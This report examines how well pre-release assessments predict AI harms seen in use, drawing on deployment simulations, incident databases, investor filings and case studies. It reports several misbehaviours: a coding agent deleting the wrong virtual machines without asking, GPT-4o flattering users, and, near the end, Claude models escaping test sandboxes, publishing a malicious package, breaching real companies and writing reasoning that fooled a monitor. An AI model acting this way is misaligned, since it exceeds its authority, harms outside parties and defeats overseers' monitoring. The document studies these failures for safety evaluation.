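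Even a developer's own records go out of date, because new tools, world events and school holidays change what people ask. In the GPT-5 releases, the rate of a typical behaviour varied more within a single release than from one release to the next. OpenAI's changes to the models' instructions during those periods may explain part of this variation. The researchers had sampled from a long period to cover more kinds of use, but later thought the most recent conversations might have given better forecasts.

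When a new ability changes what people do, using past conversations from a different period doesn't improve the forecast. If the benefits chatbot could only explain the rules before and can now submit applications too, its old conversations contain no requests to submit one. A staged release would supply some of these requests for the next forecast, but its users would bear the risk of early errors.

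Companies that buy a model can also run simulations. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank screens its customer-service agents in simulated conversations and then evaluates them with real customers. A batch of 100 simulated conversations takes less than ten minutes. The screening caught failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration before customers encountered them. But the simulation returns invented responses for tools that can change an account, so it does not test delays, stored data or unintended changes in the bank's own systems. The bank bases its deployment decisions on the results with real customers.

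### Simulating agents

An agent that edits files and runs commands is harder to simulate than a chatbot, because each step depends on the result of the one before. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the damage the developer wants to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model simulate the tools' responses. They gave this second model the original record of the task, a copy of the code as it was at the time, examples of past tool responses, and read-only network access.

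The researchers tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to an agent. Another model judged which of two versions of the same work was real and which was simulated. Without the extra information, it mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the rate was 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Realistic simulations don't guarantee accurate rates of misalignment, but when the researchers simulated a model already in use, the rates were close to the real ones.

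OpenAI has since used the method for actual releases. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's internal coding work. Monitoring of employees' use then showed an increase similar in size to the one predicted. In one incident, an employee authorised the deletion of three virtual machines. The agent could not find them, so it ran the clean-up on three others without asking, and unsaved work may have been lost.

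The agreement between the two methods is encouraging, but some of the simulated tasks came from employees' work with an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol itself, which made the simulation easier than a forecast based only on the previous model's use.

In the system card, OpenAI could not report whether its forecasts for GPT-5.5 had come true in ordinary ChatGPT conversations, because it had since changed the simulation too much for a fair comparison. It had described the earlier version as experimental and sometimes significantly biased, so it had good reason to change it. But a developer that changes its measurements with each release never finds out how accurate its forecasts were, unless it also keeps using the old measurements.

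The forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol also need some caution because OpenAI treated a predicted change as significant if chance would produce one that large less than 10% of the time, and did not correct for testing many categories. With 20 categories, about two would pass by chance alone. The simulation showed no calculator hacking, which is good news if it now reproduces real use accurately, but the simulation of GPT-5.4 had also suggested that the behaviour was disappearing.

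In September 2026, OpenAI reported that in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Customers give agents different work than OpenAI does and supervise them differently, so the improvement may not be the same for them.

### Behaviours too rare to appear in the sample

OpenAI does not expect its simulation to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. Enlarging the sample to measure them quickly becomes impractical, as the earlier calculations for random testing showed. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to learn more from a small sample. Most of them worked at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

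The researchers' method uses the fact that a model can answer the same question differently each time. A question that usually gets a harmless answer might get a dangerous one in 1 of 10,000 attempts. They call the chance of a dangerous answer the question's elicitation probability. They measure it for each test question and examine how the highest value grows as they add more questions.

For example, suppose the most dangerous of 100 questions has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. A tester who asked each question once would almost certainly see no harmful answers. But the size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third with every tenfold increase in the number of questions, it will be about 2.67 for 10,000 questions and 1.78 for 100,000. The most dangerous of 100,000 questions would then produce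 a harmful answer about 1.7% of the time.

In the actual method, *p* is the threshold that the elicitation probability exceeds for one question in *n*. The researchers take the ten highest elicitation probabilities in their sample, fit a straight line between ln *n* and −ln(−ln *p*), and extend it to larger numbers of questions. Extreme value theory, the statistics of records such as the highest flood in a century, gives reasons to expect a straight line for many kinds of data.

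The researchers tested their forecasts on questions that a language model wrote to obtain instructions for making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, the forecasts were correct to within a factor of ten in 86% of cases, compared with 72% across all the sample sizes they tried. With that margin of error, a forecast of 1% could mean a risk anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, but it can still distinguish a risk of one in a hundred from one in a million.

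The direction of the errors also matters, because a forecast that is too low gives developers false confidence. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the questions instead of focusing on the most dangerous ones.

Small risks also add up across questions, so a harmful answer can become likely even when no single question reliably produces one. Jones and colleagues forecast this combined risk too, and their forecasts from 1,000 questions were typically wrong by a factor of about 20.

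The researchers checked all of these forecasts against larger sets of questions written by the same language model, not against real use. Most of the experiments measured the chance of one particular harmful text. Real attackers change their approach when a question fails, and ordinary users find new purposes for a product. A forecast could be accurate for 90,000 questions of the same kind and still miss a danger from a different kind.

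For *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues collected 309 questions with 25 paraphrases of each. They used 30% of the resulting 7,725 paraphrases to forecast the risk from the rest. These forecasts were also reliable, but they had a similar limitation, because both sets of paraphrases came from the same collection.

Jones and colleagues suggest applying their calculation to live traffic to estimate how long a released system could run before a dangerous answer becomes likely. Monitoring would then provide warnings as well as a record of past failures, and new conversations would gradually correct the forecast as people's habits changed.

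### From a model's replies to effects on people

Everyone who wrote the deployment simulation study worked for OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in showing that it can predict the safety of its products. They published unfavourable results, including the failed comparison with a forecast of no change. But the conversations are private, so outsiders can't repeat the main analysis or choose different categories.

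The forecast and the measured rate also depend on the same automated graders. If a grader misses half of all harassing replies both before and after release, a forecast of 30 per 100,000 could match the measured rate exactly when the true rate is 60. The researchers had checked their graders in earlier work, but agreement between the forecast and the measured rate is not further evidence that the graders are accurate.

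To identify misaligned behaviour, graders also need the model's written reasoning to show the purpose of its actions. A model that wrote down less of its reasoning, or learned to disguise it, could appear to improve while behaving just as badly. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is already harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol.

The simulation covers one reply at a time. In early experiments, the researchers found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates of these rates. But a one-reply simulation cannot detect harm that builds up slowly.

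The rates also don't measure harm, and neither do Microsoft's detectors of risky chatbot behaviour. An adult may ignore a reply that breaks OpenAI's rules and be unaffected, while someone may lose money because of a permitted answer about pensions. Replies that encouraged emotional dependence were three times as common in real use as the simulation had predicted, but neither figure measures how many users became dependent.

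## Incident records compared with what companies had disclosed

Researchers can compare predicted harms with actual ones using public incident databases, which cover many organisations' systems. For each incident, they identify the responsible organisation and check whether it had named that kind of risk in a public document dated before the incident. The share of incidents with such a warning is a rough measure of how complete the organisations' predictions were.

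Comparing incident records with earlier company documents can show which kinds of harm the documents left out, but not which method finds more harms, because incident records favour monitoring. Few laws make companies publish their impact assessments, so researchers have instead used the warnings that companies give investors and the model cards that developers publish with their models.

### Warnings to investors

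Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must describe their most significant risks in a section of their annual reports. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) explains that false or incomplete statements can lead to lawsuits or criminal charges. Companies therefore have reason to write this section carefully.

In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) collected 9,001 incidents from three databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed the AI systems involved. Most of the incidents involved no company registered with the SEC, and some companies had no suitable filing from before or after the incident, which left 1,901 incidents.

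The researchers used language models to sort the incidents and the warnings into 24 risk types, such as discrimination, privacy and fraud. For each incident, they then checked whether the company had named that risk type in the filings in force at the time. They also checked whether the company named it in its next regular filing or reported the incident separately.

| When the company named the risk type | Incidents | Share |
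|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither | 950 | 50.0% |

Companies had therefore given some warning of 852 incidents, or 45%. These warnings came before the incident, but some may have come after the product's release. In its February 2021 filing, for example, Tesla warned of fatal accidents and acknowledged that its vehicles had already been in some. So part of the 45% reflects what companies had learned from use, and the share of incidents they had foreseen before release is probably lower.

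Companies named the type of risk, before or after the incident, for 67% of system failures, which include false information, security weaknesses and unreliable systems. They did so for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation, surveillance and the concentration of power. For example, in November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had warned investors about the first type of risk but not the second.

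A company that lists many risks will match some incidents by chance. To estimate how many, Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents from the same year. With random matching, companies would have warned in advance of 54% of system failures and 29% of harms to society. The real figures were 62% and 1%, so chance does not explain the gap between the two categories.

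Companies had also named the risk type in advance more often when they provided the system involved (58% of incidents) than when they only deployed it (24%).

### How much depends on the matching

The 45% figure is generous because a match requires only that the company named the right type of risk. Microsoft's statement that "AI algorithms may be flawed" counted as a warning about its Bing chatbot, which later invented facts in long conversations. In 89 of the 94 matches checked, the filing described the kind of harm that occurred, but almost half of these descriptions were as general as Microsoft's. If the benefits agency's assessors wrote only that the chatbot might make mistakes, they would get credit for predicting every wrong answer without telling the designers what to fix.

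The researchers also tried looser rules. The table gives the share of incidents whose risk the company named neither before nor after.

| Matching rule | All incidents | System failures | Harms to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same type out of 24 | 50% | 33% | 98% |
| Same category out of 7 | 42% | 33% | 58% |
| Any AI harm at all | 26% | 20% | 33% |

Even under the loosest rule, a quarter of the incidents happened at companies that had disclosed no AI harm. The result for harms to society depends much more on how harms are categorized. With seven categories, a warning about inaccurate chatbot answers also counts as a warning about damage to the information ecosystem. These are different harms, so the narrower types give a fairer comparison, but the 2% is not a precise measure of what companies overlooked.

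The study counts incidents rather than distinct harms, so a very short list of disclosed risks can score well if the same harm keeps recurring. Tesla had named the risk type in advance for 93% of its incidents, because a few warnings about driver assistance match many crashes. Between 2016 and 2019, all 36 system failures whose type a company had disclosed involved Tesla.

### Experience seldom changed the warnings

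Companies rarely disclosed a missing risk type soon after an incident, which suggests that they did not generally use their filings to record what they learned from incidents. Of the 1,049 incidents without an earlier warning, only 99, or 9%, led to a warning in the next filing or a separate report.

When companies had already issued a warning, they left it unchanged in 45% of cases and revised it without adding anything about that type of risk in another 44%. In April 2026, hackers persuaded Meta's AI support assistant to give them control of Instagram accounts. Meta had already warned investors about attacks on its AI systems, and when it next revised the warning, it added nothing about this type of risk.

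Disclosure improved. The share of incidents whose risk type companies never named fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But the companies' own incidents explain little of this. Companies began disclosing a risk type they had not named before on 972 occasions, and only 6% of these followed an incident of that type at the same company within the previous year. Almost all of the 972 came in 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT. Companies seem to have responded to general concern about AI, and perhaps to incidents elsewhere, which were too common for the researchers to isolate their effect.

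In a second, stricter study, *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) registered their plan in advance and checked company filings for the 12 months after each of 307 incidents at 21 companies. The company described the specific incident in 4 cases (1.3%) and a related legal consequence in 3 more. In most of the other cases, the filings contained general language about AI risk, but it covered both the technology and the harm involved in only 84.

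A company may respond to a problem without changing its filings. Snap added safeguards to its chatbot, My AI, in 2023, but largely left the chatbot's risks out of its filings.

### Filings are not impact assessments

Companies must tell investors about risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. A harm that costs the company nothing does not meet this standard, however serious it is for other people. Alphabet's staff could have foreseen the damage to Turkish news outlets and still had no duty to disclose it. The 50% therefore measures what companies left out of their warnings to investors, and their internal assessments may have covered much more.

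The pattern of disclosure supports this objection. The seven cases that Chincholikar and Chawla found mostly involved large losses or formal legal action, including losses of about $304 million at the property company Zillow and $478 million at Cruise, General Motors' self-driving car company. Amazon had named the risk type in advance for only 8 of its 150 incidents, possibly because a single incident makes little difference to such a large company. Companies had named the risk type for 951 incidents, but for 365 of those they mentioned only harm to the company itself in their filings.

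Filings can also make a company seem better at foreseeing harms than it is. According to earlier research that Allmendinger and colleagues cite, companies began to warn of cyberattacks after the SEC issued guidance on cybersecurity in 2011, whether or not they were especially exposed to them. A standard warning written by lawyers would count as foresight in this kind of study.

For these reasons, the filings are weak evidence about how complete assessments are. They are better evidence about incentives, since a company that considers only its own costs will overlook harms that nobody can make it pay for. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest comparing the same incidents with European sustainability reports, which might allow a fairer test because the rules for those reports also cover effects on people and the environment.

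### What developers write in model cards

Model cards are closer to an assessment, because developers write them about particular models and can include any risk, but most include none. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) examined 461,181 cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and found a risk section in 64,116 (14%). The share was 17% in a sample from 2022. About 85% of the risk sections contained nothing of substance, usually because the developer had not replaced the template's instructions, and 96% were exact copies of other sections. Rao and colleagues also report the 14% and 96% figures in their paper on RiskRAG, the reporting tool described earlier, but that paper uses the same cards, so it is not independent confirmation.

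The team then compared the risks on developers' cards with 967 risks collected from researchers' publications and 869 entries in the AI Incident Database. Technical failures and discriminatory or toxic content together made up 81% of the risks developers mentioned and 51% of the recorded harms. The table shows the other categories.

| Category | Developers' risks | Researchers' risks | Recorded harms |
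|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Excessive reliance and loss of human control | under 1% | 7% | 2% |

Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation accounted for 15% of recorded harms, but developers gave them little attention. One video model's model card warned only that it "outputs realistic faces", which would not help anyone prevent a deepfake scam.

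These percentages measure each type of risk's share of the risks listed, so a low figure does not mean that developers overlooked it. A developer who mentions fraud once among 25 risks has devoted 4% of the list to it but has still named it. Most of the models on Hugging Face are also not the ones in the incidents, so the comparison cannot show that any particular developer missed a harm that later occurred. The low share of social and economic harms among the incidents may reflect what journalists report, and Rao and colleagues regard the researchers' interest in these harms as foresight rather than error.

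The filings study also cannot show whether companies neglect misuse. Malicious use made up 43% of its 9,001 incidents but only 8% of the 1,901 it could match to a company, largely because many reports of scams and deepfakes do not identify one.

### What went wrong in the incidents

Incident records can also help show which kind of assessment could have caught each harm. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, read reports of 499 incidents and coded who was harmed and what had failed. They found problems in how people used the system in 301 incidents, including 198 with malicious use, and problems in development and evaluation, such as invented facts, in 118. Most of the incidents harmed people who had not used the system, such as the subject of a fake pornographic image.

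Testing a model's answers therefore addresses only some of these harms. An assessment that considers everyone a system affects has a better chance of finding the rest. Most of the harms were of familiar kinds, and Li and colleagues found only one that was missing from the earlier lists they reviewed, which was AI-generated material overwhelming a shared space. Several magazines, for example, had closed their online submission pages after receiving large numbers of poor AI-written stories. But researchers had tested one of the earlier lists on reported incidents, so the lists were not pure predictions.

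The coders blamed a developer's failure to anticipate a plausible use in just 6 incidents. News reports seldom include what a developer expected, so the low count doesn't necessarily mean that developers had foreseen almost everything. The researchers could see that somebody had used a voice generator for fraud, but not whether anyone had raised that possibility before release.

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, applied a similar method to 1,331 incidents involving children. The largest groups of direct harms were harms to dignity and identity (475 incidents, including 316 of sexualisation) and psychological harm (409). For each incident, they chose the failure closest to the harm.

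| Main failure | Incidents |
|---|---|
| How an organisation designed, deployed or governed the product | 779 |
| Misuse or abuse | 297 |
| The model's technical behaviour | 196 |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 |

At a school near Baltimore in 2025, a weapons detector misidentified a student's bag of chips as a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Jiao and colleagues class this as a technical failure but attribute its severity to the school's procedure, in which nobody checked the alarm before armed officers responded. A laboratory test could have measured the rate of false alarms, but assessors would have had to ask how the school would respond to an alarm to foresee the handcuffing.

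Jiao and colleagues conclude that testing models is not enough to anticipate the harms most often documented for children. The cases make this plausible, but the researchers did not collect test results or impact assessments for the systems involved. They also chose the failure closest to each harm, which draws attention away from earlier design decisions. The two coders' agreement on failures was 0.67 out of 1, below the 0.80 that researchers usually want for firm conclusions, and Jiao and colleagues treat these results as provisional.

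### What incident databases leave out

All of these comparisons depend on which harms reach a database. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe six steps to inclusion. Somebody must detect the harm, recognise that AI contributed, and record it. The record must reach someone who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition of an incident.

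Differences at each step compound into a large bias. If a dramatic harm has a 90% chance of passing each of six steps and a subtle one has a 50% chance, about 53% of the dramatic harms would enter the database, compared with fewer than 2% of the subtle ones.

Language and money affect these chances. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. The victims cannot afford to challenge it, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the system without anyone identifying the pattern. The reference set would not include such a harm, so an assessor who missed it would not be faulted.

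Slow harms are under-represented too. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, which rates the severity of entries in the AI Incident Database, warns that its scale does not capture harms that build up across many events, such as job losses. If harms to society were really three times as common as in the filings study's sample, and companies disclosed them just as rarely, the share of incidents whose risk type companies never named would rise from 50% to 57%.

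The number of incidents depends partly on how an incident is defined. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody has settled whether a repeated failure is one incident or many. Some databases include near misses, while the EU's definition of a serious incident requires actual harm.

The OECD's monitor groups news articles automatically and can split one event into several entries. When Mengesha and colleagues searched it for cases of US chatbots and self-harm, they found 8 entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles, 1 individual case remained for 2024 and 3 for 2025. In the AI Incident Database, by contrast, one entry can cover many cases. It had 12 relevant entries for 2025, but a few described whole groups of users, and the 12 entries covered an estimated total of about 10,000 to 110,000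 cases.

Companies could fill some of these gaps but seldom do. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) reports that since the AI Incident Database's editors began recording official responses in 2023, only 5.8% of new entries have had one from a company or other responsible party. Entries without a response usually lack the technical detail needed to tell whether an assessor could have found the fault.

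Companies' own monitoring also has gaps. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. These were problems in running the services and may not have hurt anyone, so the share could be quite different for harms to the public.

### When total harm rises but harm per use falls

A count of incidents also lacks a denominator. The number recorded in a year is roughly *E* × *h* × *q*, where *E* is exposure, or how often people use the system in a way that could cause the harm, *h* is the rate of harm per use, and *q* is the chance that a case gets recorded. A change in any of the three could double the count. The chance of recording can rise or fall. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that public interest in AI leads to more reports, while journalists may lose interest in individual incidents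 as AI becomes routine.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate exposure from harm in chatbot conversations where US users sought support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimated how many such conversations took place, and in how many of them the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
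| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Harmful responses per 100 conversations | 60 | 33 | 44% lower |

On these figures, harmful chatbot responses became less frequent per conversation, but their total number grew by 1.6 million. Developers need the rate to judge whether their safeguards are improving, while the total helps health services plan for the people who may need help.

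The estimates are rough, and the absolute numbers are probably too high, because they rely on OpenAI's figures for how often its models gave a poor answer in difficult conversations about suicide. A constant error would largely leave the trend unchanged. Applying OpenAI's figures to every company's chatbots adds a less predictable error, since ChatGPT's share of users fell from about 80% to 60% over the two years. If its competitors improved more slowly, the rate of harm fell by less than the table suggests. Mengesha and colleagues ran simulations to allow for uncertainty in their estimates. In 59% of them, exposure rose while harm per conversation fell. Both rose in 10%, and the remaining 32% showed no clear pattern.

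For malicious use, there is often no usable denominator, because criminals do not report how many people they try to deceive and failed attempts mostly go unrecorded. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trends for cyberattacks or deepfake scams. More reports of deepfake scams could mean that more criminals are using AI, that attempts succeed more often, or that victims have become better at recognising fakes.

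## Deployed systems whose problems appeared only in use

Incident databases seldom record what an organisation tested before release, but a few organisations have disclosed enough about a single system for outsiders to compare its pre-release assessment with what happened later. These accounts help explain why an assessment missed a problem, but they can't show how often that happens.

### Smart Check, a welfare model tested for bias

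Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to help decide which applications for welfare benefits its investigators should examine. Caseworkers already made this choice, and more than half of the resulting investigations found nothing wrong. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes, so an unnecessary investigation harms the applicant. The city wanted fewer investigations, with more of them justified.

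The city's assessment of the model was unusually thorough. The national Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry lists data protection, human rights and AI impact assessments. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which republishes a joint investigation by three news organisations. The model used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age.

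In May 2022, staff ran the first version on about a year of recent applications. Experts re-examined the applications it selected, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports, one of the three news organisations, obtained the results and calculated four fairness measures for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Selected for investigation, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
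| Wrongly selected, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly selected, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly selected, as a share of those selected | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on that measure, but Dutch applicants fared worse on the fourth. Narrowing one gap tends to widen another if the groups differ in how many applications really need investigation, so the city's assessors had to decide which kind of unfairness to count as the harm.

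The data scientists then changed how much weight the model gave to past cases from each group. After this correction, the model wrongly selected Western and non-Western applicants at almost the same rate. Internal tests also suggested it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city wrote in the register that the model treated people more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

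The city ran the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications in a 2023 pilot, which the register dates from April to July and Lighthouse from June to August. This time the model wrongly selected women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others. It also sent more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and was hardly better at choosing the right ones. In November 2023 the city ended the project, which had cost roughly €535,000.

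A better assessment could have prevented some of the excess investigations. More than half of the past cases in the training data had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers normally selected only about 7% of people. Lighthouse concluded that the model's threshold was too low and that raising it would have reduced the excess. Staff could have checked the threshold against the 7% figure before the pilot.

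They could also have found a bias against parents. Journalists at Lighthouse used the city's own data to discover that the model wrongly selected full-time parents more often than other applicants even before the correction, which then widened the gap. The city's assessment and monitoring both missed the problem because its bias analysis had not included parenthood.

The reversed bias was harder to foresee, and Lighthouse could not fully explain it. A silent trial, in which the corrected model scored new applications while caseworkers kept making the decisions, might have exposed it. But a small trial may not give a clear answer. If women made up half of the 1,600 applicants and the model wrongly selected 10% of the men, a 22% gap would mean about 80 men and 98 women were wrongly selected. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. The project's manager wanted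 roughly another year of testing, which would have reduced this uncertainty but exposed more applicants to a possibly unfair system.

The Participation Council, whose 15 members included people on benefits, had opposed the pilot from the start. It persuaded the city to use fewer characteristics and to exclude age. In March 2022 it asked the city to end the pilot, arguing that such a system was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. An outside adviser, Hans de Zwart, later warned that correcting for nationality could leave migrant women worse off. Both were right to expect discrimination, but in the journalists' account neither appears to have predicted a bias against Dutch applicants. Whether their warnings count as finding the harm depends on how closely a prediction must match what happened, as it did with companies' warnings to investors.

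### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, and withdrew it within days. The new version was sycophantic, meaning too agreeable. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before the release.

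Automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour had generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the update. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, mostly because of its tone. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and the company's guidelines discouraged it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions than to the testers' doubts and launched the update.

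The user trial was a poor check for this fault because it relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks a new training signal based on the same kind of rating probably helped make the model too agreeable. A model that has learned to win approval will tend to do well when users rate it, so the good result provided little independent evidence that the fault was absent.

OpenAI began releasing the new version of GPT‑4o on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff watched usage and feedback over the weekend and had concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days of use exposed many people to the problem. OpenAI did not estimate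 in either of its statements how many people acted on bad advice.

A better assessment would very probably have caught this fault. It was common enough for staff to recognise in a weekend of ordinary use, so grading a few hundred test conversations for sycophancy should have exposed it. OpenAI already had research on emotional reliance but had not made it part of the launch process. It has since added sycophancy tests and agreed to let behaviour problems block a launch.

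The company also said that far more people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. A sycophancy test designed for the earlier uses might have underestimated the danger.

### Prediction models and AI devices in medicine

Hospitals may depend on tests done by others. Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, sold hospitals a model that warned staff when a patient was likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals were using it when Wong, Otles and colleagues checked it against 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They published the results in 2021 as *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*.

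The Michigan team measured how often the model gave a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it. Epic had reported 76–83%, but the team found 63%, where guessing would achieve 50%. At the alert threshold they studied, the model missed 67% of the 2,552 stays that involved sepsis, yet produced alerts in 18% of all stays. Only about 12% of those alerts were for patients with sepsis.

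Hospitals could have found this fault before relying on the alerts, because the researchers needed only patient records and the model's scores to find it. Ordinary monitoring could easily have missed it. Staff who reviewed the alerts would have noticed many false alarms, but they would have had to examine patients without alerts to find the missed cases.

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Lee and colleagues examined 950 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised. Sixty of them had been recalled, 182 times in total, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Faults that appear so early may well have existed at launch, which suggests incomplete assessment more than gradual change. But a recall happens only if somebody detects and reports a problem, so the other 890 devices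 may include faulty ones that nobody has checked.

Performance can also drift after release as patients, equipment or habits change. In *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) argue that general-purpose AI makes drift more likely because clinicians and patients change what they ask as they gain experience. The Google-led team does not expect complaints and reports of serious events to be enough to detect such changes. It recommends silent trials and staged releases, followed by active monitoring that ideally covers patients' health as well.

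The paper proposes a framework and does not measure how often drift harms patients. It notes that such harm is hard to measure because developers track the model while health organisations track its use, and the two may not be able to combine their data. It also cites a review of more than 760 evaluations of language models in health care, which concentrated on accuracy and paid less attention to safety and usefulness. An accurate answer can still be dangerous, for instance if it gives details that help someone self-harm.

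### Harm during the tests themselves

Some AI systems have caused harm before their release. Developers measure a model's hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a mock network and retrieve hidden data. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and entered the real systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing website.

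Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The instructions said that the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the company that built the exercises had left a connection open.

In one exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it in less than an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used login details from it to reach further into that company's systems. In another exercise, the imaginary target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of its data.

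The two victims Anthropic managed to reach had not detected the intrusions, and Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI's announcement. Its first search missed some records. In August it found a fourth incident, which had gone undetected since January 2026. It then scanned roughly 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

The first explanation was also incomplete. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misaligned behaviour. Its researchers then reran the models from various points in the records and changed the evidence the models saw. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models tended to explain away signs that their targets were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Mythos 5 stopped only when the researchers made the evidence unambiguous.

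Anthropic says its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Once the researchers knew which conditions to recreate, they could reproduce the behaviour easily. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of simulated runs, compared with 31% and 33% for two newer models. The automated auditor was trying to provoke such actions, so these percentages are not estimates of how often the models take them in ordinary use.

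Testing had given one faint warning before release. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them on tasks designed to teach it appropriate limits, such as giving up when a task is impossible. The version without this training did slightly worse on alignment tests, but Anthropic released it because the difference was within normal variation and employees found it more usable. As with GPT-4o, people's preference for one version outweighed a weak sign of trouble. Anthropic now considers that choice a mistake.

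Anthropic also checked whether its monitoring would have caught the incidents. A monitor that reviews records afterwards flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning described everything as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. But OpenAI's graders seemed to miss misaligned behaviour when they couldn't see a model's reasoning. A monitor may therefore have to judge actions twice, with the reasoning and without it. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can interrupt a run, reliably caught the behaviour.

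In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately allowed internet access when it tested Mythos 5. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

These incidents are hard to credit to either method. They happened during pre-deployment evaluations, but a later search of the logs, which is a form of monitoring, revealed Anthropic's four cases. Developers who monitor only their released products would miss harms of this kind.

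### Outside reviews of Anthropic's assessment

Around the time of Mythos 5's release, METR (2026), which evaluates AI models independently, ran the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. METR wanted to find an upper limit to the model's abilities, but the tasks were not hard enough to establish one. This was a quick test of ability, so it was not designed to reveal how the model would behave if it reached a real company's network.

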